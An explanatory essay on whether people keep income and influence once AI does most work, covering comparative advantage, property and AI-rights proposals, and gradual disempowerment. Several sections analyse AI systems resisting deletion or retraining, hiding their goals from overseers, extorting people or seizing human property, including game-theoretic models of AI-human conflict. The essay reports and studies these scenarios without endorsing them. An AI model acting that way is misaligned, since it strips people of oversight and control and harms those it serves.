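Adding artificial labour always increases its owners' savings, but it can raise or lower workers' income, depending on how easily employers can switch between human and artificial labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of the two that employers use when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. In Edhan and Hellman's model, workers lose if the elasticity is above one divided by capital's share of income. If capital such as buildings and machinery receives a third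 of income, the threshold is three.

The model also shows how a few people could keep well-paid jobs while total labour income collapses. A job needs a person as long as it has at least one essential task that AI can't do. Suppose every job has ten essential tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks in the economy. When AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, 65 per cent of jobs still need a person. When it can do 99 per cent, about 10 per cent of jobs do, and at 99.9 per cent only 1 per cent do.

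Near full automation, total labour income and the number of human jobs shrink at about the same rate if nothing else changes. Average pay in the remaining jobs therefore stays about the same, and it rises if AI makes those workers productive enough. We could therefore infer little about everyone else's prospects from good wages among people who still had jobs. According to Edhan and Hellman, however, labour income can survive even very extensive automation if workers' productivity gains and capital growth make up for the lost tasks.

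### Cheap copies, food and land

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very capable AI. One important assumption in the usual examples is that the number of workers on each side is fixed. Marc can't be copied when his time becomes more valuable, but if an AI-hour sells for $500 and costs $2 to supply, its owners can profit by running more copies until the price falls. One of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that this can ruin human wages even if AI isn't free, as long as AI is easy to expand and cheaper than keeping a person alive.

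Smith's best reply is that more copies need more chips, and chips are hard to make. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. These limits could keep AI time expensive for years, but the high price would also reward anyone who found a way around them. They are therefore a weak reason to expect human wages to stay high permanently.

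A second objection is that wages can fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live. Comparative advantage helps determine who should do which job, but the market wage for that job may not buy enough food. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Dillon points out that this already happens. About 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished and 78 per cent can't afford a healthy diet, although they all have a comparative advantage in something.

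Suppose the person in the example with two goods works ten hours a day and needs $20 a day to live. The wage must be at least $2 an hour, so an AI-hour must cost at least $20. If an AI-hour costs $2, the person earns only $2 a day. But cheap AI would also make many of the things people need cheaper, and the person could survive on $2 a day if it came to buy enough food and shelter. Tabarrok thinks human wages will probably hold up, but he accepts that his argument is "not a mathematical deduction".

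The danger is greatest for necessities that depend on something AI also needs. A shortage of compute limits AI but not people, while both need energy and land. Smith grants that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until most people can't afford it, or the food and manufactured goods that depend on it. He thinks horses lost out partly in this way, as the city land they needed became more valuable in other uses. People have lost out this way too. Smith mentions water shortages near the Colorado River, where large farms use most of the water, and cash crops grown in India, which may have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

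This exception also weakens Restrepo's argument that total wages can't fall. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy that AI could use more profitably. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce resources may deepen the fall in wages. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise. But a worker who owned no land could earn less and pay more rent.

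Smith expects governments to prevent mass starvation by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its energy use. In the 2026 repost, he calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. His case now depends on governments being willing and able to restrain the most valuable industry in the world, as well as on trade.

This view also depends on customers who want human services and can pay for them. Smith assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits, which they can then spend on haircuts and doctor's appointments. He lists as a separate worry that AI systems might one day own themselves. They would then control much of the income that could have been spent on human services, and they would not need services such as haircuts.

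## The view that law and property will protect people who are not needed

Millions of people, most of them retired, already live comfortably without working for pay. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used retirement as a model for the human future in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone who has to leave their country and choose another. That person would look for a place where their skills were in demand, the things they liked were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. Someone choosing a place to retire would care much less about demand for their skills and just as much about the rest.

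Hanson uses "robots" for AI systems of all kinds. Most of his students wanted robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill, which he compares to preferring sickly immigrants over healthy ones. He argues that while people can still trade their work with robots, they should want robots that are productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to offer and will mostly need the robots to respect their property. He expects the economy to be so rich by then that people's "retirement income" will buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in it.

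Hanson expects this protection only if robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. He worries much less about whether they share human values, since law-abiding neighbours with strange tastes cause only minor annoyances, such as crowding a favourite hiking trail. One reader objected that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other good values too. But Hanson expects robots to keep the law mainly because it lets them get what they want by trading, rather than because engineers built them to obey.

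One weakness of the comparison with retirement is that workers who respect pensions expect to grow old themselves, while an AI system will never become an elderly human. Many workers also have parents who live on pensions, and retired people vote. Hanson therefore needs a reason to respect human property that would persuade even an AI system with no concern for people.

### Why taking one group's property could endanger everyone's

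In the online essay *The case for AI property rights*, Guive offers such a reason. Alaska contains about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Guive thinks other Americans hold back partly out of concern for Alaskans, but more because they fear the consequences. If a majority could take everything from one state, owners everywhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing.

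Applied to AI systems, the argument runs like this:

1. Many AI systems own property and depend on the others to respect it.
2. None of them can be sure what the others will do, so each judges the others by their past behaviour.
3. If some of them seize what people own, the rest learn that a strong coalition will rob a weak owner.
4. Every AI system now runs some risk of being the next weak owner, which makes its own property worth less.
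5. That loss can be larger than its share of what people owned.

The argument does not require people to do useful work. Guive points out that it would still hold if people were pure rentiers, who live entirely on income from property.

A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on the fourth step. Suppose AI systems discount future income at 5 per cent a year, so that property yielding $1 a year for ever is worth $20 to them (1 ÷ 0.05). If robbing people creates a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the same property is worth about $17 (1 ÷ 0.06), or about a sixth less. They then gain from the robbery only if people own more than about a sixth of all wealth. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, they gain if people own more than about 2 per cent. If there is no risk, they gain however little people own, unless fighting them costs more than their property is worth.

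Guive's main historical evidence comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. Economic activity collapsed, and within a few years Lenin gave up trying to abolish property. This is good evidence that a complex economy needs secure property. But the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner during a civil war, whereas AI systems would be considering robbing only one easily recognised group.

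### Who would live on property

Secure property rights help only those who own something. If the poorer half of the population owns about 5 per cent of wealth, as Piketty's figures suggest, and all income goes to owners in proportion to their wealth, then the average person in that half receives a tenth of the national average. In an economy ten times the size of today's, with the same population, that tenth would equal today's average income. But some people in the poorer half own nothing, and they would receive no income however much the economy grew.

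In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings now could support many descendants if property stays secure. At 5 per cent above inflation, for example, $10,000 grows to about $115,000 in 50 years. But a family that needs the interest to live on gets only $500 a year, and the sum never grows. People would also have to save before their wages fell, and those with the lowest wages could save least.

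Hanson accepts that richer owners could outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. He considers this a smaller worry because many goods are valuable to a person regardless of how much others have. This argument is less reassuring for necessities that depend on scarce land or energy.

A dividend such as Alaska's would give an income to people with no savings. The 2014 payment came to about $5 a day, which is a useful supplement but far too little to live on. If the payment grew by 20 per cent a year after inflation, it would reach $20,000 a year in about 13 years.

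A larger public fund would change the distribution a great deal. Suppose it acquired a fifth of every owner's capital and divided the returns equally among the population. If all income came from capital, someone who owned nothing would receive a fifth of the average income. The average person in the poorer half would receive 28 per cent of it, compared with 10 per cent without the fund.

A dividend is better protected if it comes from a fund that owns shares than if it comes from a yearly tax on AI systems. The fund would own its shares in the same way as any other shareholder, so AI systems that feared for their own shares would have a reason to leave it alone. Those who pay a tax could campaign to abolish it without taking anybody's property, and they might regard the tax itself as a kind of theft. Even with a fund, people would rely on a government to keep paying them. Alaskans, for example,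 have no personal shares in their state's fund that they could sell.

### A game that both sides lose

Hanson assumes that people and AI systems already live under a common law. But AI systems now have no legal rights, and companies own them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examine where this could lead. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with human ones, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning a fight with humans.

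If an AI system shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The old system can't pursue its goals once the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has reason to resist. If it resists, the police and courts will support the company. The system therefore has reason to fear people in general, although most of them gain nothing from the replacement.

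Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. People attack by shutting AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AI systems attack by doing whatever would stop people from pursuing human goals. Both sides have reason to make the effects of an attack permanent, because a weakened enemy might recover and strike back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
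|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI systems do better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks and gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

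The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. That order follows from the assumptions that the winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than defending. If a surprise attack were worth less than 3,000, peace could last without any new law. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

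Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help in this game. They already expect people to shut them down, so a court could do little to make their prospects worse.

### Why a right not to be harmed does little

One apparent solution is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or forcibly given new goals, but their owners could still make them work all day on human projects. In the resulting game, people can exploit AI systems or ignore them, and AI systems can attack or obey.

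| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems obey** | AI systems 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

These payoffs lead to peace. AI systems that expect to be exploited obey, because they prefer 1,500 to 1,000, and people exploit them, because they prefer 3,500 to 3,000. But the peace depends on the exploitation, because if people became kinder and left the AI systems alone, the AI systems would do best to attack.

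It is also fragile, because the right works by moving value from people to AI systems. The AI systems must end up with more than 1,000 or they will fight, and people must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer not to exploit, so the total must be more than 4,000. In the first game the total is 5,000, the amount people get by attacking AI systems that don't fight back. If that figure were 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right could bring peace.

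AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise. Every protection costs their owners something, so the owners would be tempted to withdraw protections that became expensive, and more tempted if they expected AI systems to grow stronger.

### Turning the game into repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and their interests often differ from those of their customers.

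The argument starts with an ordinary sale. If buyer and seller both keep their word, each gains 3. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. Without a court this is another prisoner's dilemma, so the sale never happens. With a court, a cheat has to pay damages, and each side is left with 2 after legal costs. Both now do better by keeping their word, so they rarely need the court.

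People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But they could make small deals. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gives the example of people selling an AI system time on a cluster of chips, which it uses for its own strange purposes, in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. If either side broke this contract, the courts would still exist to enforce it.

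The other two rights support the first. An AI system that couldn't own property would lose its earnings to its owner. If it couldn't sue over deliberate damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need a vote. They argue against giving AI systems rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because these could let the systems become much stronger very quickly or hide that they were doing so.

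Each small trade is worth only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

This doesn't rule out war, because each side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. The more future trade is worth, the less sure each side needs to be that the other will choose to trade. An AI system should choose trade worth 5,001 in total only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that people will do the same, but if trade is worth 14,000, it needs to be only 10 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to show that they intend to trade by granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak.

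Their arithmetic also treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed. That is true only if the discount is less than 0.06 per cent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking is always better. For two sides that trade every day, the 0.06 per cent limit is compatible with a discount rate of about 20 per cent a year, but if they trade once a month, the yearly rate must be below 1 per cent.

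A risk that trade will stop lowers the value of future trade, as discounting does. If AI systems expect to need nothing from people after another thousand trades, those trades are worth 3,000 to them and an attack is worth 5,000. The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 however late it attacks, so it loses everything it earned from trading. An AI system that could keep its earnings would compare the attack only with the trade still to come, and a long history of peaceful trade would not deter it.

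There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had similar abilities, and neither group could cheaply make everything the other sold.

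### AI systems with nothing to gain from people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with the most capable AI systems. An AI system has two reasons not to attack people, the losses it would suffer in the fight and the future trade it would give up. Neither would deter a system that could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work or property. They conclude that granting or withholding rights would make no difference with AI systems this powerful.

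They give the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so a peaceful deal leaves another 20 per cent to divide. If AI systems had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 per cent, they could expect about 94 per cent from fighting and people about 5. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but people would get only between 5 and 6 per cent. If AI systems were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, they would have no reason to offer people anything.

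Trade in resources can't support people for ever either. AI systems might buy land or minerals from people at first, but once they had bought what they wanted, trade would continue only if human labour was worth something to them. Salib and Goldstein think it could be for a long time. They rely on Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage and accept its exception for resources, such as energy, that people also need.

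Rights might even help a moderately powerful system become an unstoppable one, because it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not doing this, with heavy penalties and compulsory disclosure. They also suggest that people build ways to deter an attack, such as an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips. AI systems depend on those chips more than people do, so threatening their production would give people leverage even if human work were worthless.

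Guive says the main difference between this proposal and his own is that Salib and Goldstein assume AI systems will want to buy human labour. Hanson and Guive think people can be safe after that demand has gone, provided AI systems still need to trust one another.

### Legal freedom and peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI systems to have the legal freedoms of adults, shares much of this reasoning. He expects AI systems with their own goals to appear well before any of them could take over the world. A system whose owner could alter or delete it at any time might try to escape or ask for more freedom. If people answer every request with tighter control, the system does best to hide its goals, and people have to watch it more and more closely. If it could own property and make contracts, it could state its goals openly and bargain.

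Barnett applies this to a standard example, an AI system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. With roughly human ability, the system would be foolish to steal, because people might catch it and switch it off. It would end up with more paperclips by earning money and buying them. Barnett adds that if AI systems turn out to want what people want, people would lose very little by granting the freedoms, because the systems could give their income to people. He would also keep some controls.

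A critic replied that the paperclip maker would do even better if it could own property and also get away with crimes. AI systems don't fall ill, for instance, so some might profit from secretly starting a pandemic. The critic also argued that human law works because most people follow its norms without calculating whether they would gain from crime, so the authorities have to watch only a small minority. If nearly everyone in a society made that calculation, somebody would have to watch the police and judges too.

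Barnett thinks people learned to respect property and contracts because doing so worked, and that AI systems in a similar situation would learn the same. He points out that cheating with ChatGPT spread through schools because it was effective, and expects schools to change their rules until cheating no longer works. This example supports his claim that habits follow incentives, but the claim also implies that AI systems would respect human property only as long as doing so benefited them.

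In the long run, Barnett expects people to lose most of their influence over the world peacefully, without coming to harm. He argues that as AI systems come to dominate the economy, they will find it easier to attack people but will have less reason to. He compares people's future position with that of hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, others might have good reason to fight them. Barnett thinks people could still have a comfortable retirement, because AI systems would make the economy so much richer.

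The earlier calculation about robbery supports part of this, since people are a less tempting target when they own a smaller share of wealth. But hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and settlers who wanted it for their own use, whether or not they felt threatened. Barnett's critic also warned of extortion. AI systems acting together could demand payment for not attacking, and could demand more as they stood to lose less by attacking. People would be right to pay, since war would be worse, but they might be left with almost nothing. Barnett accepts that extortion could happen. He doubts it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, though he admits he hasn't fully defended this view.

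### A rule of law that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, reject this view in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt there will be many independent AI systems that need the rule of law. One system might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might merge or jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals.

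Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if there were many AI systems, they could respect each other's property while ignoring people's. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer will rob his neighbours. Similarly, an AI system could take what people own without alarming other AI systems. In the calculation about robbery, the added risk would then be zero, so the AI system would gain from robbing people. Human law has always treated animals this way, and until fairly recently people often ignored the property of other human cultures too.

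They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey decisions the mice make by running across a board. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident the humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. They think a world in which people legally owned almost everything, but AI systems could do everything better, would be just as unstable.

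The best reply for Hanson's side is that hens and mice were never part of the property system. A hen has no debts, shares or contracts, so taking its eggs breaks no agreement that anyone else relies on. Such agreements do link people's property to everyone else's. If an AI system lends money to a company with human owners and other AI systems seize the company, the lender may lose its money too.

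Something like this happened in Portugal. A historian quoted by Salib and Goldstein describes how the Inquisition seized all the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. People who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not recover it, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. Although the Inquisition was persecuting a specific religious minority, merchants outside that group became afraid too. Their fear didn't save the victims, since the Inquisition kept what it took while others bore most of the cost, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

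AI systems would also have to agree on whose property to respect. Guive considers a rule that protects only those with superhuman skill at coordinating. If AI systems varied widely in ability, the weaker ones would have reason to resist such a rule, because they might be excluded next. A rule that protected all AI systems and no people would be more dangerous, because it wouldn't give the weaker systems this reason to resist. Guive replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that people and AI systems who work in the same organisations might form alliances against other mixed groups. Hanson recommends encouraging this by having people and robots live among each other, under institutions that treat them as similarly as possible.

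Guive gives the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better organised than he is, yet it doesn't take his stock. The comparison leaves out the state, which is stronger than both of them and would punish the theft. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, people would have no stronger third party to turn to.

Guive acknowledges that some peoples did lose everything. His clearest case is Tasmania, whose people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had far simpler technology than the British colonists. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and deported the survivors. He thinks something similar is most likely to happen to humans if a separate and very powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly. He estimates only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of an explosive feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, because they would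 have a fixed supply of chips and would need to produce their own data. He describes the data behind this estimate as extremely noisy.

The remaining disagreement is about how AI systems would come to trust one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to inspect each other's minds, or to redesign themselves so that others can see they are honest. People could do neither. Guive answers that neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, are opaque even to themselves, and that if two AI systems built a third to enforce their agreements, one of them could hide a flaw in it. He is right about today's networks, but more advanced systems might solve the problem. An AI system that could read another's intentions directly would not need to judge it by how it had treated people, and could help rob them without fearing for its own property.

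## The view that people lose influence once they are no longer needed

Property owners depend on courts and police, which have not always protected everyone. A fourth group of writers thinks that governments, companies and armies serve ordinary people as well as they do mainly because they have needed people's work. These writers expect such organisations to serve people less well as that need disappears.

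In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee were fairly hopeful that people could use ownership, votes and revolt to make up for lost wages. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, is more worried that people would lose political influence along with their jobs. He distinguishes augmentation, where machines help people do things they couldn't do before, from automation, where machines do what people already do. A worker with a bulldozer earns more than one with a shovel because the bulldozer needs a driver. If it could drive itself, most of the gain would go to its owner.

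Brynjolfsson traces workers' bargaining power to the knowledge in their heads. Nobody can learn everything it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so a company depends on what many different people know. It can't buy that knowledge outright, because employees take it with them when they leave. This lets them ask for higher pay and a voice in decisions. Once the knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and do without the employees.

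Brynjolfsson thinks that even if a fully automated economy shared its output widely, people who lived on their share could do little if those who controlled the technology decided to cut it. Wealth would also give the owners political power, which they could use to keep their position. He calls this situation, in which people without power have no way to improve their lot, the Turing Trap. The name refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human.

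### Economies, states and cultures that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence these systems unintentionally, because none of them can run without human work and thought. A system that let too many people starve or despair would eventually stop working. The paper suggests that this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

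Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and most of the country's income goes to workers, so most of the economy is people making things for other people. Cafés try to sell coffee their customers like because those customers have money, and most of them have money because they work. If AI systems did the work, the money would go to the systems' owners, or perhaps to the systems themselves, and businesses would make things for those buyers instead.

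Competition would speed this up. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals that didn't. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take over, so employers would find fewer skilled people and rely on AI more. People might still grow richer through shares or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produced. In a worse case, suppliers would stop making some necessities because too few customers could pay for them.

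Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this dependence encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, because they wanted skilled workers and motivated troops. AI systems might do much of a government's work better and more cheaply, and a country that refused to use them could fall behind its rivals. The law might also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help if AI systems drafted and interpreted it.

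Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Harmful ideas can spread, but an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with their community. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on ideas, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, developers trained later models on data that included those posts, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak, since Sydney became famous only because people enjoyed reading about it.

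Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one of these areas to spread to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would have more money for lobbying and advertising, and a strong reason to oppose limits on automation. If they blocked those limits, they could automate further and grow richer.

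Using one system to repair another can also backfire. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the government replaced lost wages with state payments, people's welfare would depend even more on the state just when it had less reason to look after them, because it would no longer rely on their taxes.

People could lose influence this way without anyone wishing them harm. Lowenstein points out in a Hoover Institution interview that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to grow their feed.

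*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a path that no society is known to have followed to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But people might interrupt the process themselves, because the first to lose their jobs would still have votes, and most others would still have jobs they could refuse to do.

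### Income that does not depend on people

Drago and Laine give a blunter account in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They argue that governments and companies care about people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, offered free meals and laundry to attract programmers they needed. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax.

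Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, get most of their money from oil or minerals. Such a government needs a road from the oil field to the port, but better schools would hardly raise its income. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

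Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have similar effects, because it too would come from expensive assets controlled by a few companies and governments. They think the effects would be stronger for two reasons. Oil runs out eventually, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. An oil state also needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and AI could take over all these jobs.

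The argument applies even to work that people want other people to do. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but a government that expected no return from educating children would have less reason to pay for one, and parents without wages could not pay for one themselves.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, while mining provides about a third of Congo's. But the share of revenue that comes from resources explains little by itself, because it is about the same in Norway and Congo and their citizens live very differently.

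The historical evidence has a similar problem. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies tend to adopt the values that suit their technology. Almost all farming societies had rigid hierarchies, while industrial countries did better with educated workers, wealthy consumers and freer citizens. But lords in farming societies depended completely on peasants' work and, like slave owners, could often take it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work or make it not worth taking by force.

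### Taxes, strikes, soldiers, votes and revolt

Citizens can withhold the taxes, work and military service that their leaders depend on, and they can impose costs on those leaders by voting them out or rebelling. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) traces human leverage over AI to the same two sources, AI's dependence on humans and the costs humans can impose on it.

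Suppose a government taxes wages and profits at the same rate. If wages make up 60 per cent of all income, they provide 60 per cent of the government's revenue, and it can't afford to ruin the people who earn them. If wages fall to 5 per cent of income, the government could lose all the tax on them and still keep 95 per cent of its revenue.

In practice, many governments depend on wages even more than this. Brynjolfsson notes that the top American federal tax rate in 2021 was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He compares two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The company with employees brings in far more tax because its employees also pay tax. Brynjolfsson criticises this system because it encourages companies to automate, but it also gives the government a financial reason to want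 people in work. Higher taxes on AI profits could fund support for people who lose their jobs but would weaken that reason.

If a strike completely stops a firm that earns 100 a day, the firm will soon agree to a pay rise that costs 20 a day. If AI systems can do 90 per cent of the work, the strike costs the firm only 10 a day, and it would rather let the strike go on for ever than agree to the rise. A few workers could still have great leverage if nothing ran without them. For example, if only people could repair the power supply, a strike by the repairers would still cost the firm 100 a day. But they might use that leverage only for themselves, and they would lose it once machines could do repairs.

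Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and they come from the population they may have to control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government therefore can't treat that population too badly, or its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Drago and Laine describe how weapons have changed this dependence before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and power became concentrated among them. Iron later made it possible to arm many more men. Power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

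Automated weapons could have the opposite effect to iron. A ruler with a robot army would need no recruits and would not have to worry that soldiers might refuse to attack a crowd that included their relatives. The ruler would still depend on the people who built and controlled the machines, but that group could be very small.

Automation could weaken even elections, which may seem the safest of these tools because people would still count votes the same way. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials, police and soldiers would refuse to help them stay, but automated forces might obey whoever had the passwords. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic possibility, in which elections continue but voters can change little by replacing politicians, because the politicians depend on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and carry them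 out.

People could also become a minority of voters. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine robots that gain legal rights, join the workforce and soon outnumber people as both customers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and people protest but no longer have enough votes or money to stop it. They offer this to illustrate how things could go wrong. The scenario depends on people giving robots the vote, which even Salib and Goldstein don't propose.

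Oman suggests that the threat of revolt, the last resort, can protect people whose taxes a ruler does not need. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, then kept the same autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies faced credible threats of revolt and spent money on welfare to stay in power.

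This protection might not last if rulers become harder to overthrow. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100, and neglecting the population creates a 20 per cent chance of losing power. The ruler should be willing to spend up to 20 on welfare to remove that risk. If surveillance and armed drones reduce the risk to 1 per cent, welfare is worth only 1 to the ruler. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to reduce the risk in this way by helping governments detect a revolt early and defeat it cheaply. They add that a ruler who has bought off the population can return to repression once the danger has passed.

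### What happened in countries with oil

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether governments become less democratic when they don't need taxpayers. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were similarly linked to authoritarian rule, but exports of other commodities were not. This fits the theory, since growing crops usually takes many more workers than pumping oil.

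Ross tested three explanations for why oil wealth might hinder democracy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also spend more on internal security. And growth based on oil may not bring the wider social changes, such as better education, that tend to lead to democracy. AI income could have all three effects, since a government could pay people from AI profits, replace police officers with machines, and see little return from education.

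Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, dispute the link between resource wealth and authoritarian rule. They argue that most earlier research compared countries with each other, using data that began long after many had started exporting oil or minerals. Such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of oil from that of a country's history, culture or geography, because a country might have been authoritarian before anyone found oil there.

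Haber and Menaldo instead assembled much longer historical records and asked whether each country became less democratic as its dependence on resources grew. They found no sign that it undermined democracy or held back the move towards it. They also found that the earlier results were fragile under standard checks.

Their method suits the question better, because the theory is about what happens when a particular government stops needing its taxpayers. But Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti as finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already fairly democratic. Harm in some countries and benefits in others could also average out to zero. The dispute continues, so Drago and Laine are too confident when they treat the harm as well established.

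The oil evidence can't settle the question about AI either way. Every government in these studies still needed human soldiers, officials and oil workers. Even if oil income did no harm under those conditions, AI income might do harm once a government needed none of these people.

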